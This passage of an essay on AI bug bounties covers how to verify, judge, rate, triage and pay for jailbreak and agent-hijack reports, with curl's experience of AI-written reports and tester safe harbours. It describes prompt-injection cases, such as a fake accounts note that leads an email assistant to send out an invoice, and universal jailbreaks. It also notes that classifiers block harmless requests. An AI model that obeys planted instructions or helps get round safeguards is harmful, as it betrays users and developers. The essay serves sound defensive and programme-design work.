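The number of questions also changes the difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) required answers to ten questions. Suppose a prompt has an 80% chance of getting an answer on each try, independently of other tries. With one try per question, the chance of getting all the answers is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, for ten questions and 0.8⁵, or about 33%, for five. Allowing three tries per question would raise the chance for five questions to about 96%. Rules for this kind of challenge should therefore fix the number of tries, which OpenAI's public description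 of the GPT-5.5 bounty doesn't specify.

For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI also offered a smaller prize to the first team to get all ten questions answered using several prompts. This is sensible because an attacker who needs a different trick for each question is slower than one with a universal jailbreak, but may end up with the same information.

A bounty on one model also needs an end date, or people will keep working on a version the developer no longer cares about. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the GPT-5.5 bounty into a continuing private programme that began with GPT-5.6. It kept GPT-5.5 in scope until 27 July, which gave people who had nearly finished an attack time to submit it.

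### What "half the time" means in practice

OpenAI announced its 50% requirement for agent hijacks without a number of repeats. Suppose a developer runs each reported attack ten times and accepts it if at least five runs succeed. If the attack's true success rate is p and the runs are independent, it passes with probability

P(pass) = Σ C(10, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 10

where k is the number of successful runs and C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the ten runs succeed. An attack that really works 30% of the time has a 15.0% chance of passing. One that really works 60% of the time has a 16.6% chance of failing. The developer would therefore make the wrong decision on about one in six or seven such reports, even with a perfect judge.

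More repeats help, but slowly for attacks close to the threshold.

| Runs | Successes needed | A 30% attack passes | A 60% attack fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 15.0% | 16.6% |
| 30 | 15 | 1.7% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 25 | 0.2% | 5.7% |

These errors matter more when most reports are weak. If a developer receives 80 attacks that work 30% of the time and 20 that work 60% of the time, and tests each one ten times, about 12 of the weak attacks and 17 of the strong ones will pass. About two-fifths of the accepted reports would then fall short of the published standard. Resubmission makes this worse, because someone who can submit the same 30% attack three times, with slight changes of wording, has a 39% chance of having it accepted at least once.

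To avoid running every attack 50 times, the developer could start with ten runs, accept an attack that succeeds eight or more times, reject one that succeeds two or fewer times, and run the rest another 40 times. An attack with a true success rate of 30% has only a 0.2% chance of being accepted after the first ten runs, and one with a true rate of 60% has a 1.2% chance of being rejected.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Ten runs within a few minutes on one account could all depend on the same temporary setting, and an agent that remembers earlier tasks may become suspicious or more compliant. Using fresh accounts and spreading the runs over a day or two reduces the problem. All the runs should also use the same version of the product, since an update halfway through can make a valid report fail the test. An attack that works 30% of the time but fails the test is still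 a flaw, and the developer's engineers should see it even though the developer may not owe a bounty for it.

### Programs, models and people as judges

A person or a program has to decide whether each run succeeded. For the email assistant, a program can check the log of outgoing mail. This takes little effort and is consistent, but it can still produce errors. The program would record a false positive if the invoice went to the user's own second address, and a false negative if the assistant pasted the invoice into a message and the program looked only for attachments.

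Bounty programs have more trouble judging forbidden advice. In *Jailbreak Evaluation*, 0DIN, a bounty platform for flaws in AI models, describes its approach. For some weapons-related tests, software checks a reply for technical content that a dangerous answer would contain, gives each item a weight and adds up the score. Researchers can run the test themselves, and a reply that scores at least 70% is eligible for submission. Because they can check this before writing a report, there are probably far fewer disputes. But a reply could contain the right terms and still be useless, and a researcher who can see the score can keep adjusting an attack until it passes, much as attacker models learn to exploit a scoring rule.

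A model judge can assess a reply's meaning, but a single overall rating is often crude. *JADES* (2025) proposes marking replies the way examiners mark exams. The system breaks a harmful question into smaller ones that cover the main points, checks whether the reply answers each, and combines the results. To take a harmless example, a long, confident bread recipe that left out the yeast might get a high overall rating but would lose marks on the question about ingredients. The judge must still be able to detect that the yeast is missing, so in a specialised field the developer needs experts to write or check the smaller questions.

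Another option is to have several judges recheck anything the first one passed. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) did this for automated attacks on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. The attacks covered 7,826 harmful requests and took hundreds of thousands of attempts, too many for people to read, and a panel of judges reviewed every apparent success. This removes false positives, but it can't recover real successes that the first judge marked as failures, because they were never sent to the panel.

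Nasr and colleagues' contest let contestants appeal to a human. Contestants rarely challenge a decision in their favor, so appeals mostly correct wrongful rejections and rarely catch reports that were wrongly accepted. A bounty that offers appeals should also have a second person read a random sample of accepted reports without seeing the first verdict.

If a developer accepts an invalid report (a false positive), it pays for nothing and its engineers spend time on a flaw that doesn't exist. They may even block harmless requests in an attempt to fix it. Other people also learn that such reports earn bounties. If the developer rejects a valid report (a false negative), the flaw stays open and the person who found it learns that reporting is a waste of time. Some of these people will stop reporting, and others will publish what they found.

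It makes sense to screen reports leniently at first and judge them strictly before payment. Suppose 15 of every 100 reports describe real flaws. An automatic screen that keeps 90% of those and 20% of the others would leave about 31 for people to read, including 13 or 14 of the real ones. Reviewers would read less than a third of the reports and miss one or two real flaws, which an appeal might recover.

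### Rating severity

Valid reports can range in severity from nuisances to emergencies. Software security has long used a common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), to score flaws from 0 to 10, but jailbreaks had no agreed equivalent. In mid-2026, Anthropic began developing one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, partly to help developers triage new findings.

The draft that Anthropic then published covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through Low, Medium and High to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

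- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. It gets the maximum of 4 if the output is as good as a specialist's, or speeds up specialists considerably, with severe consequences if misused. If many of the outputs are wrong and only an expert could tell which, the score is lower.
- Breadth is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability gets 0.
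- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack. This concerns skill with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill in hacking.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets full marks. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, gets 0. IT Brief New Zealand lists a step in between for techniques that a standard red-team effort would find.

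The scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but never lower. Two invented reports show how this works. In report A, a short prompt from a public forum gets a model to find weaknesses in a practice website that free scanners also find. In report B, a specialist has spent four months on a technique and disclosed it only to the developer. The technique gets the model to find serious, previously unknown flaws in many kinds of software, fast enough to save experts weeks of work, but a skilled user needs hours of retries each time.

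| Axis | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because free tools already do this | 4, because it greatly speeds up experts' work |
| Breadth | Not needed | High |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not needed | Low |
| Discoverability | Not needed | 0 |
| Result | CJS-0 | A provisional level that reviewers may raise |

Report A rates CJS-0 on the first axis alone, because any jailbreak with no capability gain gets that rating, even if the prompt is public and easy to use. Report B loses marks on the last two axes, which could keep its provisional level below Critical. Anthropic's draft gives several reasons for raising a level, and at least one might apply to Report B. The model might have found a new and critical flaw in widely used software, or the developer might have no way to block the technique soon. By comparison, SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that a public prompt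 that works across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4.

Ratings can also change after the developer has set them. If someone leaks the technique in report B, its discoverability score immediately rises from zero to the maximum. Anthropic illustrates a change in the other direction with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output would be rated CJS-0. Developers therefore need to date each rating and revisit the ratings of open reports.

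Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), written after Anthropic first outlined the four criteria but before the fuller draft came out, called them a reasonable start. Its main objection is that they ignore where the model is deployed. A jailbreak that is a small problem in a customer-service chatbot is a large one in an agent that can change a company's live systems. The draft lets reviewers consider how a jailbreak combines with other open findings, but it has no criterion for what the model can access. This may be tolerable for a developer rating flaws in its own model, but a company that has built a product on the model needs to do its own assessment.

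The article also cites CVSS as a warning. Many organisations used its scores to decide what to repair first, although the scores didn't show whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine was exposed. The US government eventually replaced repair deadlines based on CVSS with a decision process that includes such factors. Companies could misuse a jailbreak scale in the same way.

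A third complaint is that developers would own the scale that rates their products. The author would prefer it to be run by a group such as the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, a project of the security nonprofit OWASP, and discloses being a founding member of that project. Its founding members also include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so moving the scale there would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

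Adding up the axes creates another problem for bounties. A technique that its finder has kept quiet scores lower on discoverability than one already circulating. The lower score fairly reflects the immediate danger, but a developer that paid strictly by level would pay finders less for being discreet.

### Following a report through triage

Suppose someone reports that a message disguised as a note from the accounts department makes the email assistant send out an invoice. The first check is whether the report has enough detail to reproduce the problem: the full text of the message, the account settings, the date and a log of what the assistant did. Anthropic's bounty for ordinary security flaws doesn't pay for reports that lack this kind of detail. The same rule is fair for AI flaws as long as the developer tells people beforehand what to include.

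The report then has to reach the right team. Many AI flaws involve both the model's behaviour and software permissions, and a reporter can't be expected to know how the company divides them between teams. OpenAI's safety and security bounty teams may pass reports to each other, so choosing the wrong form shouldn't get a good report rejected.

After reproducing the attack, the developer checks for duplicates. Another person may have already reported a fake calendar reminder that does the same thing. The wording is different, but both attacks may work because the assistant follows instructions in email. To check whether they share a cause, the developer can apply the fix for the first report and replay the second attack. If the second attack still works, it should count separately. If it fails, the two probably share a cause, but a broad change such as retraining can stop several unrelated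 attacks, so the reviewers should also look at where each attack got through.

Some reports describe behaviour that isn't a flaw. For example, the assistant might have sent an invoice because the user had told it to forward all invoices to an accountant. In its work on cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic doesn't try to prevent techniques that reveal a model's system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model, because it publishes them. Listing such cases in the rules will save reporters and judges some time.

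Other reports describe real bugs that aren't security flaws. For example, the assistant might misread a date and file an invoice in the wrong folder, with no attacker involved. Triagers need a separate category for these reports so that they reach the engineers without counting as security flaws. This may turn out to be the largest category. At curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, about 43% of vulnerability reports earlier in 2026 described ordinary bugs, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026).

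The last step is to fix the flaw and test again. The number of runs needed depends on how often the attack worked before. If it used to succeed 60% of the time, ten failed attempts in a row would happen by luck only about once in 10,000 times, so the fix clearly had an effect. If it used to succeed 10% of the time, ten failed attempts in a row would happen 35% of the time without any fix. After ten failed attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After a hundred, that upper limit falls to 3%.

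After fixing a reported attack, a developer should at least replay the original. An attacker model can also write a few hundred variations, which will show whether the fix blocks the underlying technique or only the original wording. When a reported technique got past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that, according to Resilient Cyber, blocked it more than 99% of the time, but that figure applies only to that technique.

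The developer should also replay a set of harmless requests to check that the fix hasn't broken the product. For example, the repaired email assistant should still send an invoice when its user asks. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block some harmless requests as a safety margin. A wider margin stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work.

In *curl security moves again* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, lists what his team wants from a system for tracking reports. Reports should start private, and the team should be able to write comments that the reporter can't see, label reports, ban abusive users and limit how often people can submit. Stenberg also wants to publish every report once the team has dealt with it, including the invalid ones. When curl tried GitHub's reporting feature, the team found that the feature lacked several of these functions and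 sent the full text of each report by email, where a secret could leak.

### Machine-written reports

The language models that developers want people to test have also made bug reports much easier to write. The best-documented case is curl, which is ordinary software, not an AI system. But it had a paid bounty, a small team and a maintainer who has written about the results month by month.

During 2025, curl received more than twice as many reports as in previous years, and a growing share were what Stenberg calls "AI slop", meaning long, plausible descriptions of flaws that didn't exist. LWN describes several ways he tried to stop them. He had reporters declare on a form whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Bans did little, because people could open a new account the next day. Public shaming had some effect, but not enough.

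curl then removed the money. The project announced the end of its bounty in January 2026, closed it on 1 February and moved its reporting to GitHub at the same time. Reports fell sharply. As Stenberg (2026) noted in his weekly summary of 12 February, though, slop had already turned up in the new inbox. Because the team had changed the payment and the platform together, nobody could tell which had reduced the flow. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, still without rewards.

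Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April slop had stopped being a problem, but reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Between 15% and 16% described real vulnerabilities, which matched or slightly exceeded the rate before AI-written reports became common. Nearly all the reports showed signs of AI help. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend.

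Reports kept arriving in large numbers after curl ended its bounty. They improved, perhaps because people who had been sending in nonsense for money stopped, but AI tools also got better around the same time, and the two effects can't be separated from curl's experience alone. Its experience shows that many people will report flaws without payment when a machine does most of the work of finding them.

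Good reports turned out to be a heavier burden than bad ones. In May, Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg as saying that curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that his wife had raised concerns about his working hours. At a confirmation rate of 15% to 16%, one report a day means roughly one real vulnerability a week, plus six reports that someone has to read carefully before rejecting. Reviewers can often dismiss nonsense in minutes, but they need much longer to assess a detailed report of a real, harmless oddity.

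Even when specialists run a strong tool, the people who receive its findings still have a lot of work to do. Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, which uses AI to look for flaws in open-source software, produced 45 findings about curl. Stenberg's team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs, and the last recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have created the vulnerability it described.

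curl's next response is to share the work. From 26 October 2026, it will ask people to report flaws of low or medium severity openly on GitHub, where anyone can help assess them, and will keep only the more serious ones private. More than 90% of recent submissions fall below the level that would stay private. The cost is that attackers will be able to read about a flaw before users have the fix. Stenberg accepts this for minor flaws. A developer with a working jailbreak on a live product would be taking a larger risk, since anyone could copy the prompt and use it the same day.

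Several AI bounties already admit only people who apply, which makes a ban harder to evade than it was at curl. An AI bounty can also require submissions that a program can run, such as the exact email to plant in a test account, and have the program try each one ten times before anyone reads the explanation. A made-up flaw would fail before a reviewer spent any time on it. Automatic testing would help less with duplicates, since an attacker model can turn one working jailbreak into hundreds of differently worded reports that all pass. The developer could group similar submissions automatically, have a person examine one from each group, and limit how many reports a newcomer can have open at once.

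## Paying and protecting testers

People kept sending reports to the curl project after it stopped paying for them, so money isn't the only reason people look for flaws. But payment affects which flaws they look for and how long they keep trying. Testers also take risks that payment may not make up for. A company could ban their accounts, sue them, or forbid them to describe their work.

### What each payment scheme encourages

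| Scheme | What it encourages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly or task fee | Steady work on whatever the organiser assigns | A lazy attack earns as much as an inventive one |
| Payment per valid finding | Flaws that are quick to find and easy to prove | Testers avoid targets that may yield nothing |
| Prize for the first universal jailbreak | Long, private work on one hard problem | Everyone but the winner may work for nothing |
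| Ranked prizes | As much as possible of whatever earns points | People far from the top have little reason to continue |
| Shared pool | Large numbers of successes | Each success reduces the value of the others |

An hourly fee is the only scheme in the table that pays testers even when their attacks fail. A specialist who spends a week failing to get past a filter has still produced useful evidence about it. But people can earn the fee without trying very hard, as some of Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers did when they reused a template. An organiser can read a sample of each person's attempts and rehire those whose attacks vary.

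When testers are paid per finding, they earn nothing for work that turns up no flaws, so they will sensibly start with whatever looks easiest to break. If only the first report of a flaw earns money, they also have a reason to submit a thin report quickly rather than take the time to make it thorough.

A prize for the first universal jailbreak encourages people to attempt something much harder. In its biology bounties of July and September 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first team to get every question answered using several prompts. Its April 2026 announcement of the GPT-5.5 bounty did not list the $10,000 prize. A race like this gives competitors no reason to share partial progress. Once somebody has won, a person with a different jailbreak gains little by reporting it unless the developer pays for that one too.

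Organisers can combine payment schemes. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* divided $171,800 in five ways during a month-long contest in March and April 2025. About half the money, $86,000, went to leaderboards that ranked contestants by how many forbidden behaviours they had produced and on how many models. Repeating a behaviour on the same model earned no extra points, so contestants had a reason to move on after a success.

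Another $45,000 went into shared pools. In Gray Swan's example, a $15,000 pool split among 3,000 successes would pay $5 for each. If contestants succeeded 6,000 times, each success would pay $2.50. A pool fixes the organiser's bill in advance, but contestants can't know how much they will earn per success until the pool closes. It also encourages them to attack weaker models, because a success on the easiest model pays as much as one on the hardest.

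Gray Swan set aside $25,800 for $300 prizes for being first to get a particular model to produce all of a week's behaviours. This gave contestants some reason to finish with one model before trying the next, but the prize was the same for the hardest model as for the easiest. The first 50 newcomers to succeed got $100 each. The remaining $10,000 went to the 20 people who found the largest number of harmless requests that the models refused. Other organisers should consider copying that last prize, because a developer that pays only for successful attacks doesn't learn how often its safeguards obstruct legitimate users.

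Contest rules can also exclude methods that a real attacker would use. Gray Swan has banned scripts and other automated tools from its Arena to keep competitions fair. The ban is reasonable for a contest of human skill, but it means the results cover only attacks that people write by hand.

### A contest that rewarded short attacks

The contest that Nasr and colleagues ran shows how a scoring rule can shape what people submit. Each successful attack scored 5,000 points minus the number of tokens, or word fragments, it contained. The organisers offered $200 for the shortest successful attack on each of the 40 challenges, and anyone could "steal" the prize by finding a shorter one. They also offered seven ranked prizes, from $8,000 for first place down to $250 for seventh. If every challenge paid out, these prizes would add up to $22,600, but the paper gives the total as $20,000 and doesn't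 explain the difference.

Assuming the organisers added up each person's scores, the points mostly rewarded breaking more challenges. Cutting an attack from 100 tokens to 50 gained 50 points, while breaking another challenge gained nearly 5,000. But the $200 prizes depended only on length, so a contestant with no chance of finishing in the top seven could still win money by removing as many words as possible from an attack while keeping it working.

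The length penalty makes the contest's totals hard to interpret. Contestants succeeded 265 times against Spotlighting, one of the defences, but many of those successes could be shorter and shorter versions of a few ideas. The penalty may also have lowered the success rate, since anyone looking for the shortest possible attack will submit many that are slightly too short to work. Nasr and colleagues say that the penalty encouraged innovation and produced more and better data, but they didn't run the contest without it, so nobody can check this.

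Real attackers seldom need to be brief, because an email or web page can hold several paragraphs of planted text. Some of the successful attacks that the researchers' own search program wrote imitated lengthy office procedures. A contestant who thought of something similar had a financial reason to shorten it or try something else. Short attacks do make it easier for engineers to see which words matter. A developer could get this benefit without distorting the search by paying for the original attack first, then offering a small bonus for a shorter version.

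For a small challenge at the DEF CON 33 convention, Gray Swan offered four prizes of $250 for the attacks that most impressed a panel of judges, and told contestants that speed wouldn't matter. This probably encourages more unusual attacks. But contestants have to guess what the judges will like, and two panels might choose different winners.

### What developers pay now

The largest rewards in late 2026 were for very different kinds of work.

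| Programme | Top reward | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty, from July 2026 | $50,000 | A universal jailbreak |
| OpenAI's safety bounty, from March 2026 | $7,500 | Hijacked agents and other safety flaws |
| OpenAI's security bounty, from November 2026 | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses | An exceptional software flaw |
| Gray Swan's contest, October 2026 | $300,000 shared among the winners | Indirect prompt injections against agents |

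OpenAI raised its biology reward from $25,000 to $50,000 when it made the programme permanent. The reward is for "a universal jailbreak", but the announcement doesn't state whether a second person who finds a different one would also be paid, so applicants should ask before they start.

OpenAI's security bounty covers conventional software flaws. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a main product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one up to $100,000.

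OpenAI then multiplies the base reward. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità*, the multiplier is 1.30 for a recently launched feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report, with another for testers in the top loyalty tier. The published total implies that the loyalty multiplier is also 1.15:

$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* points out that the $172,000 is OpenAI's worked example, not a sum it has paid. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities* reported in 2025 that the $100,000 base had replaced a maximum of $20,000.

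The change is greater for less exceptional flaws. In another of OpenAI's examples, reported by Clubic, the reward for a way to take over someone's ChatGPT account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577, which is the $30,000 base with the same three multipliers. A newcomer who reported the same flaw in an older feature could earn no more than about $34,500, even with a high-quality report. Loyalty bonuses may keep experienced testers from leaving, but they also mean two people can receive different amounts for the same discovery.

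OpenAI also applied the new rates to unpaid reports and topped up bounties from the previous 30 days, Pogorelec reports. This is a sensible precaution, because testers who expect a rise and know it won't cover earlier reports have a reason to withhold a flaw until the new rates start.

Developers can raise rewards temporarily. In 2025, Neowin's *OpenAI has just increased its bug bounty rewards five-fold to $100,000* reported that OpenAI had doubled its rewards for one class of flaw, to between $400 and $13,000, until 30 April. These flaws typically let a user open someone else's records by changing an identifier in a request. A temporary bonus is useful when a developer has just changed part of a product and wants testers to check it first.

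The safety bounty pays much less. Quinn gave its maximum as $7,500 when it opened. If that limit still applies, a person who can make an agent leak a stranger's data may earn much less than someone who finds a software flaw with a similar effect. People who are good at both kinds of attack will tend to spend their time on software.

Gray Swan's October contest had the largest prize fund of the four programmes. Kahn names Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI as its sponsors. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that contestants attack "production agent harnesses", the software that connects a model to its tools in a real product. It lists Reflection's own model, Beam, among the targets, so Reflection is helping to pay for attacks on its own system. The fund is seven and a half times the $40,000 that contestants shared in Dziemian and colleagues' contest a year earlier,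 but winning any of it probably takes more work because the models have become harder to hijack.

### What a prize is worth to a tester

A large prize can be poor pay. Suppose a biologist expects to spend 100 hours on a bounty and has a 5% chance of winning its $25,000 first prize. The expected pay per hour is

(p × R + q × A) / h

where p is the chance of winning the first prize R, q is the chance of getting a partial award A instead, and h is the number of hours. With no partial awards, this comes to 0.05 × $25,000 / 100, or $12.50 an hour.

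| Change to the bounty | Chance of first prize | Chance of partial award | Expected pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% of $25,000 | None | $12.50 |
| Prize doubles | 5% of $50,000 | None | $25.00 |
| Prize doubles, and so does the number of equally able entrants | 2.5% of $50,000 | None | $12.50 |
| Prize stays the same, with partial awards | 5% of $25,000 | 20% of $5,000 | $22.50 |

Doubling the prize therefore makes the work more attractive only until enough other people join. Each tester then earns $12.50 an hour again, though the developer still benefits because more people are looking for the jailbreak.

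Partial awards also reduce the risk of earning nothing. With a single prize, the biologist has a 95% chance of earning nothing. Adding partial awards lowers that to 75%. Someone who entered 20 such bounties in a year, about 2,000 hours of work, would have a 36% chance of earning nothing all year if each bounty offered only a single prize, but a 0.3% chance if each also offered partial awards. Even very good testers will do something else if they can't afford that risk.

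A partial award is worth less if the developer says only that it may pay one, as OpenAI does. If the biologist thinks there is only an even chance that the company will pay it, the expected rate drops from $22.50 to $17.50. Publishing a fixed sum for, say, three out of five answers would make the same award more attractive.

A prize can buy a developer more hours of testing than hourly pay would. If 20 people each spend 100 hours competing for a $25,000 prize, the developer gets 2,000 hours of testing. The same money would buy only 250 hours from a contractor charging $100 an hour. But the developer can't choose how the contestants spend their time, and many of them will try the same things.

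Past contests suggest that low average pay is normal. According to Croft, in *Agent Red-Teaming*, nearly 2,000 people took part in Gray Swan's $171,800 contest. They attacked AI agents 1.8 million times and succeeded about 62,000 times, so the prize money averaged around $86 per person, or $2.77 per success. Dziemian and colleagues' contest also averaged about $86 per person, with $40,000 for 464 people.

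The 50 busiest people in that second contest averaged about 4,800 chats each. If they had shared all the money equally, each would have received $800. At one minute a chat, each would have worked 80 hours for $10 an hour. The actual prizes were surely less equal, so a few people may have earned a decent wage while others earned almost nothing. Many presumably took part because they enjoyed it, wanted to learn or hoped to be noticed. An organiser that relies on those motives should make sure the contest is enjoyable, teaches people something and gets their work noticed.

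### Do higher rewards bring better findings?

The best evidence on paying testers comes from ordinary software. In July 2024, Google raised its main bug bounty's rewards, which had barely changed since 2013. The maximum for flaws in its most sensitive products rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least sensitive stayed the same. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the flaws reported before the increase with those reported in the six months after it. Its data run from January 2023 to December 2024 and cover 957 distinct vulnerabilities found by 487 people.

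They measured how the number of findings responded to payment as an elasticity, the percentage change in findings divided by the percentage change in the average payment. An elasticity of 1 means a 50% rise in the average payment comes with 50% more findings.

| Type of finding | Per month before | Per month after | Change in number | Change in average payment | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
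| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | +37% | +177% | 0.21 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | +55% | +230% | 0.24 |
| Exceptionally good reports | 1.5 | 4.7 | +211% | +157% | 1.34 |

Flaws in the most sensitive products increased by three a month, from a baseline of roughly one every three months. The estimated elasticity for these products was 7.24, but it is based on so few flaws that the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 32.4.

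People clearly moved towards the best-paid products and wrote more of the reports that Google's reviewers considered exceptional. There is weaker evidence that the flaws they found were more severe, because the number of severe findings rose but their share of the total didn't clearly change.

Google's estimated monthly bill, calculated by multiplying the average payment by the number of findings, also rose from about $53,000 to about $202,000. If the higher rewards caused the entire increase in findings, each additional finding cost around $11,500, including the extra Google paid for flaws that people would have reported anyway. A developer can limit this cost by raising rewards only for the findings it most wants, as Google partly did.

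Wang and colleagues found that the number of newcomers each month stayed about the same. But a small group of newcomers were unusually productive, and returning participants found more of the high-value flaws. The researchers think there may be two kinds of participant. Professionals choose their targets partly by the reward, while others report flaws they happen to find and care little about the exact amount. If that's right, a higher reward mainly changes what a few dozen skilled people do.

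Other things could have contributed to the results. Google launched a separate bounty for its cloud products in October 2024, which may have attracted attention. When the researchers excluded all cloud-related flaws from the analysis, the overall increase disappeared, though high-value findings still rose. In two Google programmes whose published rates hadn't changed, the number of findings rose by a statistically insignificant 11%, but the average payment rose by 76%. Average payments can therefore change a lot without a change in policy, which makes the elasticities less reliable than they look. Most of the researchers worked for Google, whose reviewers decided which reports were exceptional.

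### How far the software results carry over

Skilled people choose the work that pays more, and this is the finding most likely to apply to AI bounties. If a developer pays far more for account takeovers than for agent hijacks, skilled testers will probably favour account takeovers.

Raising rewards probably won't have the same size of effect in AI bounties as it did in Google's. Google paid for every distinct flaw, so two people could both earn rewards in the same month. A single prize for a universal jailbreak has one winner, and raising it may only lead more people to compete for it. Biology bounties also admit only applicants the developer accepts, so a higher reward can't bring in anyone the developer rejects.

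Money may also have less effect when people don't believe that extra work will help. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, where bonuses improved the work only if people thought more effort would produce better results. A tester who has watched a model refuse for 40 hours may reasonably doubt that another 60 will help, whether the prize is $25,000 or $50,000. Partial awards address this doubt better than a bigger prize does, because they show testers that they're making progress.

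The study ended before AI tools became common in bug hunting, so the same rise in rewards today might bring far more machine-written reports. OpenAI's bonus for good reports could help; according to Clubic, it is 15% for a demonstration that engineers can reproduce. But a capable model can also produce such demonstrations, and the developer still has to check them.

OpenAI's own rate increases may eventually provide better evidence. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports that the security bounty rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, or about 12 a month. If OpenAI publishes monthly figures by severity from before and after November 2026, outsiders could see whether the new rates changed anything. For the biology bounty, it would also need to publish how many people tried and for how long, since few jailbreaks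 could mean few attempts.

### Protecting testers from bans and lawsuits

Good-faith testing looks much like misuse from the outside. A person checking whether an email assistant can be tricked into leaking invoices has to send it malicious messages, and the developer's monitoring may flag the account. Terms of service often forbid such attacks, so the tester could lose access to the product or be threatened with legal action.

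In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI developers not to sue researchers who follow the company's disclosure rules (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour). Because a company can't always tell a researcher from a criminal, they suggested letting universities or other trusted organisations vet researchers, and giving anyone who loses an account a fair way to appeal.

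Promises of legal protection and account access both matter, because researchers can't continue without an account and may be afraid to report anything without legal protection. Lawyers at a researcher's employer may also stop a project if the AI company promises only to decide later whether the work was in good faith.

Companies have adopted parts of this proposal. OpenAI widened its existing safe harbour to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research after seeing a draft. In January 2026, HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Customers that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised and to exempt it from conflicting terms of service. Adoption is voluntary, so testers still have to check each product's rules.

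A developer also can't make promises on behalf of other companies. OpenAI's safety bounty covers attacks through MCP, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools, but requires testers to obey the terms of any third party involved. Someone who plants instructions on a public forum to see whether an agent follows them could break the forum's rules even with the developer's permission. Giving testers a copy of the forum to attack is much safer than expecting them to read every site's terms.

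OpenAI's bounty also covers ways around account bans. Testers looking for these have to deliberately do what normally gets people banned, so the rules should specify which accounts to use and how to restore them afterwards. The rules should also require testers who accidentally reach a real person's data to stop, report it and delete any copies.

A developer should give testers who follow the rules the same protection whether or not it accepts their reports. Most attempts to break a strong model fail, so a promise that covered only valid reports would leave most testers unprotected.

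### Secrecy, credit and the right to publish

OpenAI's GPT-5 biology bounty required a non-disclosure agreement covering "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", and its GPT-5.5 bounty had the same terms. Gray Swan only asked participants in its $171,800 contest to keep their attacks private until 30 days after it ended. Its Arena rules normally lift the restriction when all the prizes for a challenge have gone out, so the restriction mainly stops contestants from copying one another.

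There is a good case for keeping dangerous findings secret. If a tester gets a model to give useful advice on making a biological weapon, the answer remains dangerous even after the developer blocks the prompt, and others could copy the prompt before a lasting fix is ready.

One of the usual arguments for publishing software flaws is also weaker here. People who learn of a flaw in their phone or web browser can install an update. People who might be harmed by a misused chatbot can't, because only the developer can fix a model that runs on its own servers. Publishing the prompt before the model is fixed therefore gives the public little protection.

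Secrecy has drawbacks, though. Other developers may never hear about the weakness, even though an attack that works on one model can also work on others, as happened in Dziemian and colleagues' contest. Outsiders can't check whether the developer fixed it, and a developer under commercial pressure may delay a fix if nobody else knows one is needed. Keeping a jailbreak secret also doesn't stop a criminal from finding it independently.

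A nondisclosure agreement that covers communications is especially hard to justify. Read literally, it could stop a tester from saying that the company took six months to reply, even though this would not tell anyone how to misuse the system. An agreement that covers every finding could also keep failed attempts secret, even though publishing how many there were would not endanger anyone.

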